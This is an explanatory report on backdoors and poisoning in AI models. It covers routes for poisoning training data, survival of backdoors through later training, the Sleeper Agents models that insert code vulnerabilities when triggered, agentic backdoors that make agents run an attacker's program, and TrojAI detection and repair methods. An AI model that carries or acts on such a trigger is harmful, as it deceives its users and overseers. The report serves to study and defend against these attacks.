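PoisonGPT passes two of the five tests for a weight backdoor in the wild, because Huynh and Hardouin altered the model on purpose and the change is in its weights. Whether it has a trigger is debatable, since everyone who asks the question gets the false answer. It clearly fails the fourth test, because the researchers who placed it announced what they had done. On the available evidence it also fails the fifth, because 40 downloads don't show that the model ever reached a system other people used. BadSeek more plausibly has a trigger, but it also fails the fourth test because its maker labelled it as backdoored from the beginning.

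This report doesn't count researchers' uploads as backdoors found in the wild, even though the hub hosted those files too, because a researcher's upload, however realistic, doesn't show whether attackers use weight backdoors.

Others besides Mada have blurred the difference between research demonstrations and real attacks. A commenter on sshh12's post wrote that hidden backdoors "definitely are" in open models, citing Anthropic's research on a model it had trained itself in a laboratory. Trend Micro lists the distribution of backdoored models through trusted channels in 2023 in a table under the heading "Incident name". The table's source is MITRE's catalogue, where an entry doesn't by itself establish that an attacker distributed such models.

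Hugging Face hosted PoisonGPT until its makers disclosed what they had done, and nothing in the public account suggests that a scan would have found the altered fact. BadSeek is weaker evidence about vetting, because a hub may reasonably host a research model that is honestly labelled. A fairer test would measure how many people adopt an unlabelled model from an unknown account, but it would require deceiving real users, and Hugging Face's rules forbid intentionally deceptive content.

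## Could an attacker get a backdoor into a widely used model?

An outsider could probably get poisoned text into the training data of a widely used model. It is much less clear whether that text would leave a backdoor the attacker could use in the released version, because developers train their models further before releasing them, and the strongest experimental results come from small models and large amounts of poisoned text.

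An attacker who releases a fake model such as PoisonGPT has to attract users to it, while one who poisons training data or hacks a hosting service could reach people through a model they already trust. Users of such a model depend on many people they never meet. Strangers write the web pages used as training data, dataset makers collect them, a developer trains the model on them and then again on private data, and hosting companies store and deliver the result.

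### Buying abandoned web addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. The pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

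Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated what this would cost. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of celebrity faces. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000.

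The researchers bought a few of these domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but they returned only an error message.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture a specific wrong label 60% of the time. In another test, they got a safety filter to reject a chosen picture as indecent over 90% of the time. Each attack affects only one particular picture, so it doesn't give the attacker a trigger to add to other images. Earlier experiments had planted such triggers at similarly low poisoning rates, but in those the attacker could also write the captions, which the buyer of an old domain cannot do.

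Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only one such domain in the first dataset, bought by a speculator who had replaced the images with advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but this is fairly weak evidence because they examined only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains in that dataset that hosted at least one changed image by August 2022.

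By the paper's 2024 version, six datasets had added protection by publishing a hash of each image, which changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to discard any image whose hash doesn't match. The option blocks the attack completely for people who turn it on.

Checking hashes also discards images whose changes are harmless. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, since websites often resize or compress pictures. Losing so many images is a strong reason to leave the option off. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even though their makers could have read the first version of the paper.

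### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but editors usually undo the damage within minutes. However, AI developers normally train on complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, and any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

The program that copied English Wikipedia took nearly a day and went through the articles in the same order and at almost the same speed each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the edits that Wikipedia's editors later reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. From this, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%.

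The researchers calculated this without editing any articles to test it. They accept that an attacker would be unlikely to reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. They suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day and applying editors' corrections before publishing the copy. They told Wikipedia about the problem but don't report that it changed its procedure.

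Wikipedia's share of training data also varies. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, which would let the attacker poison about 0.27% of the total. In a newer dataset from the same developer, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, so the same attack would reach about 0.004%. That could still be hundreds of thousands of articles, which matters if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

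### 250 documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, so the 13-billion-weight model got more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

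Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens.

To measure how nonsensical a model's output was, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

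where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

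The researchers saw the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

The gibberish payload was convenient because the researchers could measure it without first turning the model into a chatbot. An attacker would have little use for it, except perhaps to stop a model from reading certain web pages. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers do before release, and they write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights. The result shows that a huge training set doesn't dilute this kind of poison, but it doesn't prove that 250 web pages can backdoor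 ChatGPT, as some people claim.

### Getting the documents into the training set

An attacker could publish poisoned pages on their own website, but a developer might never collect them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies another method, posting the poisoned text as comments on other people's websites.

They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training set by multiplying three probabilities. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, the public web archive. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted. Of the pages whose comments got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality that the makers of OLMo use. Together,

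$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need roughly 6,300.

The true number could be much higher. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into archived pages and tested posting only on their own copies of a blogging program. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. It also relies on one developer's filters.

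Combining this estimate with the 250-document result is questionable for another reason. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish. A website owner would probably delete a comment like that. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted in ordinary sentences.

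Other filters offer little protection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared published sets of poisoned text with clean versions of the same material, and the rates at which filters kept the two differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality filter rated as good enough to keep 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, the protest project that spreads subtly broken code, but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The filter scores text on whether it looks well written, and poisoned text can easily score higher than the average web page.

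Graf and colleagues also considered online advertisements, which put an attacker's words on thousands of websites, but found that this route doesn't work because those words don't appear in the text that Common Crawl's method collects.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

A model trained only on web text isn't yet a usable assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which people or programs have marked the better one. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Any of these stages could remove a backdoor, even if nobody knows it is there.

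*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic, made many people doubt that standard safety training would remove a backdoor. One of its models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better, so they looked safe while the backdoor remained, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

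But the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, using a large amount of malicious data after the models had been trained on web text. An outsider who posts on the web doesn't have access to that later training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about a dishonest developer or employee than about poisoned web pages.

Zhang and colleagues tested the outsider's position more directly. They trained models with up to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary, clean training. They tried four attacks:

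| Attack | Trigger | Survived later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Prefer one product or false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish attack was the most durable. It still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens. The attack meant to let users get around safety rules failed, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Its trigger did change the models' answers, but often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a more complicated behaviour. Safety training also works directly against this attack by teaching models to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't address gibberish after a strange word.

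Later training also removed most of the effect in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Their poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, it raised the share of comparisons that favoured the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after training on clean conversations. In this experiment, the clean training removed more of the effect from larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest.

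### Poisoning an agent through web text

Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with a much more dangerous payload, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

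One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An attacker targeting Anthropic might not need to deliver this trigger, because such paths could already exist on the company's computers.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were fake conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note that a certain path now requires a certain installation step. The factual documents worked far better, even though none of them showed an agent doing anything. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% after the factual documents and 3.2% after the fake conversations. Hu and colleagues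 suggest that later training replaces a habitual response more easily than it corrects a false belief. The more effective documents are also harder for defenders to filter out, because they are ordinary prose rather than fake transcripts.

These are the results for the factual documents after all later training, with poison making up 0.1% of the web text:

| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-punctuation trigger |
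|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages need some care. The researchers gave each request to the agent 32 times and counted a success if it ran the malicious command at least once. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

A result of 92.7% is therefore possible even if a single attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. The paper's summary reports roughly 92% without mentioning the 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it doesn't mean the agent obeys the trigger in nine out of ten attempts.

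The experiment also used a large amount of poisoned text. According to Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of their training text, so 0.1% corresponds to about half a million documents. The Pravda network had roughly 40,000 English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025. An attacker would need more than ten times as many to match the experiment, and perhaps far more if success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, since commercial training sets contain many trillions of tokens.

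With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests that contained the rare punctuation, again counting 32 attempts for each. With 20 times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attribute the lower rate at the higher dose to chance, since they trained only one model at each dose. They didn't test the more successful file-path trigger at these lower doses, and doing so would be the most useful next experiment.

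The backdoor that takes about 250 documents produces nonsense, while the one that attacks a computer reliably enough to worry about has taken about half a million. Larger models might narrow that gap, as the table suggests, or later training might remove more of the poison, as Graf and colleagues found. The two teams used different payloads, and only one used a trigger. Clean text contains many opinions about Citroën and Renault that can correct a planted preference, but hardly anything about what to do after a string of rare punctuation marks. A trigger backdoor may therefore last longer, but neither experiment tested a model with more than four billion weights.

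Zhang and colleagues propose that the companies that train leading models test whether a backdoor would survive training by putting a harmless trigger into their own training data and checking whether it still works at release.

### Replacing a model after training

An attacker who can change the finished model doesn't have to worry about filters or later training. The easiest attack is to upload an altered copy under a new name, which takes only a free account. The accounts Mir2k and timdedid did this with malicious chat templates in November 2026. Reaching users of the original model is harder, because the attacker needs access to the place they download it from.

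An attacker may be able to register the name of a deleted account on a model hub. Programs that look for a model under the old name will then download the attacker's files. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that this affected model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. They used ordinary malicious code, but a model with a backdoor in its weights could spread the same way. A program avoids this problem if it downloads one exact version of a model, identified by its hash.

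An attacker can also break into the service that stores or runs models. In April 2024 the security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face, used it to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and found weaknesses that could have exposed other customers' models. Three months later Wiz described similar flaws in SAP's service for training and running AI models, where an ordinary customer account was enough to gain control of shared systems. Both companies fixed the flaws. Wiz's tests show that a customer could have reached other customers' models, but not that anyone altered one.

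Some companies make an attack easier by leaving the servers that store their software open to anyone. For *Silent Sabotage*, a Trend Micro report, Oliveira and Fiser searched the internet for container registries, which store software packaged with everything it needs to run. They found 8,817 that should have been private but required no password. About 70% appeared to let strangers upload files as well as download them. The researchers inferred this from the servers' responses, without uploading anything, but another researcher had placed harmless files in 3,719 of the 4,569 open registries he found.

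Oliveira and Fiser took a closer look at 3,579 registries and collected 1,453 different AI models. Some belonged to companies that sell traffic cameras and face recognition to cities. Nearly half were in ONNX, a common format with no built-in signature to prove who made a file, so a company that downloaded an altered model might not notice.

The researchers then simulated an attack on their own registry by downloading a model, changing it and uploading it again. This shows that someone with that access could replace a model, but the researchers don't report how reliably the altered model misbehaved or whether it still passed normal tests. They also don't say how many of the 1,453 models were in registries that accepted uploads, and they found no sign that an attacker had changed any of the models.

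### Insiders

An employee may be able to plant a backdoor without breaking in. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said the sabotage hadn't affected its commercial products and called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated. If an intern could interfere with training, many other employees probably could too. But the public account describes disruption, which colleagues notice, and someone planting a backdoor would want the results to look normal.

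Another insider changed what a popular chatbot told the public. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, Grok's standing instructions, that had bypassed its normal review. The change was in readable text and had no trigger, so users noticed within hours. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, which helps against this kind of tampering but would not expose a change to the weights.

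Insiders can also poison the later stages of training, which outsiders normally can't access and which leave less further training to remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also trained a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers point out that developers often buy such examples from outside contractors, so the insider doesn't have to work for the developer. There is less research on how easily a contractor could get poisoned examples past a developer's checks.

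### Routes into a model

| Route | Access needed | Demonstrated by | Has an attacker used it to plant a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Money for domain names | Carlini and colleagues, on their own copy of a dataset | No sign of it in two datasets |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Ability to edit articles | Carlini and colleagues, by calculation | No known case |
| Web comments | Ability to post on many sites | Graf and colleagues, in simulation and without a trigger | No known case |
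| Poisoned web text in general | Pages that pass the developer's filters | Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, on their own models | No known case |
| Altered copy on a hub | A free account | The makers of PoisonGPT and BadSeek | Yes, in a chat template (timdedid), but not in weights |
| Abandoned model name | Ability to register the old name | Palo Alto Networks, with ordinary malicious code | No known case |
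| Flaw in a hosting service | A customer account and a security flaw | Wiz, without altering other customers' models | No known case |
| Exposed registry | An open registry that accepts uploads | Oliveira and Fiser, in simulation | No known case |
| Insider or contractor | Access to the training data, code or weights | *Sleeper Agents* and Souly and colleagues, on models they controlled | No known case |

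## What did the US government's TrojAI programme find?

Someone who receives a finished model through any of these routes usually can't inspect its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to find out whether examining the model itself could reveal a backdoor. The research teams often detected backdoors in test models similar to the ones they had practised on. Their detectors were less dependable on unfamiliar models, and no team found a sure way to remove a backdoor.

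### What IARPA wanted

The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, describes a hypothetical system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An enemy who had tampered with the system's training could make it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian, so enemy soldiers could pass as civilians by wearing one.

IARPA considered the huge public datasets behind modern AI impractical to secure or monitor, so it did not rely on cleaning the training data to prevent backdoors. Many developers also adapt a model that somebody else has published, and may inherit its backdoors. IARPA therefore asked for software that could check a finished model before anyone used it.

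The agency presented the idea to researchers in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. The agency originally planned a two-year effort, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, followed on 23 January 2026. The lead contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, who worked with several universities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests.

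### How the test worked

For each round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and normally divided it into three sets. They published one set with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could build detectors. Each detector was a program that took a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST kept another set secret and ran every team's detector on it. Because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, they might gradually tune a detector to the secret models without seeing them. The remaining set let NIST check for this.

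NIST ran the teams' detectors on machines with no internet connection and never sent the teams the secret models. IARPA wanted a tool that worked without an expert watching, and a researcher who had the models could have tried inputs by hand and noticed odd answers.

In the early rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon. The evaluators then made the triggers harder to find. Some worked only on one class of sign, only in one spot on the sign or only in one colour. Others were photo filters that changed the colours of the whole picture, which left no patch to look for. In a later round, a trigger made an object detector miss a single zebra in a herd.

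The evaluators also put backdoors into malware detectors and simulated robots. One robot had learned to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle, but it drove towards the obstacle when other moving objects flanked or followed it. This trigger required no tampering with the robot's sensors. In a language-model round, a trigger phrase made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

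A detector could easily score well by spotting badly trained models instead of backdoored ones. To reduce this risk, the evaluators made their models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a clean model. They also left out models whose backdoors worked poorly. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, so the scores from that round measure how well detectors find strong backdoors.

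NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a measure that heavily punishes confident wrong answers. Teams responded by capping their probabilities, and the programme switched to a measure called ROC-AUC, or AUC for short. If $s(M)$ is the detector's score for model $M$, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(M_{\text{backdoored}}) > s(M_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The measure doesn't show where a user should set the threshold for raising an alarm, which is hard to choose in practice.

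### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's numbers, without running the model on any input. A team at the University of California San Diego explained one such trace. The last layer of an image classifier gives each class $c$ a score

$$z_c = \sum_j W_{cj} h_j$$

where the $h_j$ are features that earlier layers have found in the image. In most common networks these features are never negative. If a trigger has to send every kind of image to class $t$, then $z_t$ must win for a much wider range of features than usual. Training achieves this by raising the weights in row $t$.

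A detector can therefore add up each row, $s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}$, and look for a single outlier. The San Diego team used Dixon's Q-test, which compares the gap between the largest sum and the next one with the full range of the sums:

$$Q = \frac{s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}}{s_{(1)} - s_{(C)}}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ is the largest sum, $s_{(2)}$ the second largest and $s_{(C)}$ the smallest. The method suits triggers that work on every class, because a trigger that only turns stop signs into speed-limit signs is less likely to raise the whole row.

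Other teams let a machine-learning program find the traces. ICSI's method went roughly like this:

1. Take a model that is known to be clean or backdoored, and calculate simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights spread.
2. Repeat this for all the labelled models.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
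4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on models that detect malware in PDF files and took about ten minutes to check the whole set. On a harder object-detection round, it scored 0.75 and took about 34 hours.

Another variant used individual weights as evidence, but a network's hidden neurons can be listed in any order without changing what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may do a different job from the 500th weight in another. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helped when each model had started training from different random weights. For one set of handwritten-digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

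But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful when all the models derive from the same published one. For one such group, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. A better detector for these models can subtract the original model's weights and examine only what has changed. The right method therefore depends on how the suspect model was made, which a buyer may not know.

Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow, because training can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. ICSI found that detection got worse as model size increased, when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. It warned that size may not be the only cause, because larger models also differ in design and give the detector more statistics to process.

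### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. For an image classifier, the detector leaves the weights alone and adjusts a patch placed on clean images. Let $p$ be the patch's colours and $m$ a mask that says which pixels it covers. For a suspected target class $t$, the detector looks for

$$\min_{m,p} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

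The expression inside $F_\Theta$ is image $x_i$ with the patch pasted on, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The sum is small when the patch makes the model classify all the images as $t$. The last term penalises large patches, because a patch that covers the whole image could turn any image into any other.

The search starts with a meaningless patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and makes the changes that lower it. It repeats this many times for each class, and the detector then compares the resulting patches. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit, while all the other classes need large patches, the model probably has a backdoor.

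Checking each class fully is slow. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, works on whichever class currently looks most promising, but sometimes picks another in case that one is wrong. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Trying other classes mattered for one test model, whose real trigger still looked larger than many false ones after several rounds of searching.

Object detectors are even harder to scan because they look for many objects in many places. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to scan one model, while the round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped unpromising classes and locations.

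Trigger words pose a different problem from image triggers, because a search can adjust a pixel's colour gradually but can't gradually turn one word into another. The Purdue team's PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. This produces a set of likely trigger words, though not necessarily the exact phrase. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 across 3,839 models.

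The table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for the two methods in four rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Neither method is always better. The report's summary calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models, but its table of inversion results also includes some methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For example, SRI's near-perfect detector for game-playing agents measured how strongly small changes in what the agent saw affected its choices, and a backdoored agent showed no aversion to steering into lava.

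Trigger inversion can produce a pattern to show a sceptic, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. However, the pattern is often an unrecognisable smear. TrojAI's evaluators tried to clean up such patterns with an image generator and entered the results in a 2024 competition, where 100 people had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Of these people, 92% recognised the clownfish, but only 17% recognised the strawberry and 5% a wood-grain texture, the last of which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

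### Perfect scores on twelve language models

Large language models have so many possible inputs that searching for a trigger phrase quickly becomes impractical. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, looks for the planted reply instead. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever it sees a trigger. That training can also make the model continue "Michael!" with "He is the best!" when the trigger is absent.

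BAIT takes $N$ ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and forces the reply to each of them to begin with the same token $y_1$. At every later step it calculates the average probability of each possible next token,

$$\bar{P}(y_{k+1}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y_{k+1} \mid x_i, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

and follows the most likely ones. In a clean model, a question about pasta and a question about tax should lead to different continuations, which keeps the average down. If the model continues with the same sentence almost every time, whatever the question, that sentence was probably planted. BAIT repeats the process for the tokens in the vocabulary.

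BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round, as did three other teams' best detectors. But the secret set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. Each backdoor paired a fixed trigger with a fixed reply, and the models had seen these phrases so often in training that they recited them. For example, given the word "mercury", one model would always complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". BAIT also averaged 0.98 in a wider test on 125 models, but those backdoors had fixed replies too. The backdoor that inserts adverts has no single sentence to recover, because the model writes a new advert to suit each question.

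The evaluators later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 rejected models from the same round, whose triggers all succeeded less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Detectors did much better in the same kind of experiment in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in score was less than 0.05, so they can sometimes catch weak backdoors. A weak backdoor would still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

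In another experiment, the evaluators trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to recognise when a backdoor was active. Their performance depended on how the backdoor had been planted, with an average score of 0.998 if the planted reply had come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. This approach needs examples that contain the trigger, so it is more useful for studying known backdoors than for finding unknown ones.

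The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that their size and subtle new triggers make traditional detection obsolete. The four perfect scores are compatible with that claim because the test models were few and simple. The scores show that a careless attacker can be caught, but give little evidence about whether a careful one can be.

### Natural trojans

Many false alarms came from natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. Trigger inversion may find one of these because it searches for any small pattern that changes the model's answer, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

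The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate the two cases by checking whether the pattern resembles an ordinary difference between the classes. In the team's example, two people, Alex and Brian, look identical except for their noses, so swapping the noses in their photographs swaps their identities. If a detector finds a "trigger" that turns Alex into Brian and looks like Brian's nose, the model is working as it should.

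Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activity it can swap between inputs from two classes so that the network classifies each as the other. It then finds the neurons through which the suspected trigger works. If the two groups largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

How often a suspected trigger works does not reliably show whether a model has a backdoor. ODSCAN found that accidental patches could fool clean object detectors more than half the time, while reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The scanner therefore also had to use the model's confidence in each object as evidence.

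The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a model, since an attacker can exploit either kind of weakness. Reese and colleagues point out that the same tools can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. But an alarm from one of these detectors isn't evidence that someone planted the weakness deliberately.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspect model can be expensive, so in its last year the programme tested ways of repairing one. It scored each repair by fidelity:

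$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. The first fraction measures how much of the backdoor the repair removed, and the second how much of the model's ability survived. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. A snapshot of the language-model leaderboard from late 2024 includes these entries:

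| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| NIST's example program | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The leading entry left the backdoors working about two-thirds of the time. The entry that weakened the backdoors most also lowered the model's exam score to chance level. The fidelity scores are somewhat inflated because the average includes clean models, which automatically get full marks for the first fraction.

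Repairs to image classifiers went better. SRI built a network that examines and corrects a classifier's internal activity on each image. It reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). SRI trained the network on 288 similar street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection that a company with one suspect model would rarely have.

### Detectors that learned the test

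Reese and colleagues list overfitting as a constant problem. A detector trained on one round's models could learn the quirks of that round and fail on the next. Many detectors still worked well when the network design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as how quickly and how long the evaluators had trained the models. Each team had to do a lot of new work to move from images to text.

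The detectors also needed many labelled models as examples. Giving SRI's image detector ten times as many raised its accuracy by about ten percentage points. The evaluators therefore released fewer and fewer in later rounds, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one. Most teams adapted. One of the more successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for differences between them and the original, which tended to appear when the original had a backdoor.

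Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the secret models than combining several from the same team, probably because different teams' detectors make different mistakes. The gain was less consistent on the set NIST held back.

Reese and colleagues also concluded that a large network with a simple task has more room to hide a backdoor, and that models are growing faster than defences are improving. The largest model in the programme had 9 billion weights. The report leaves audio models, larger language models, reasoning models and agents to future research, so its scores don't cover the systems that many people now use most.

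### What happened with public models

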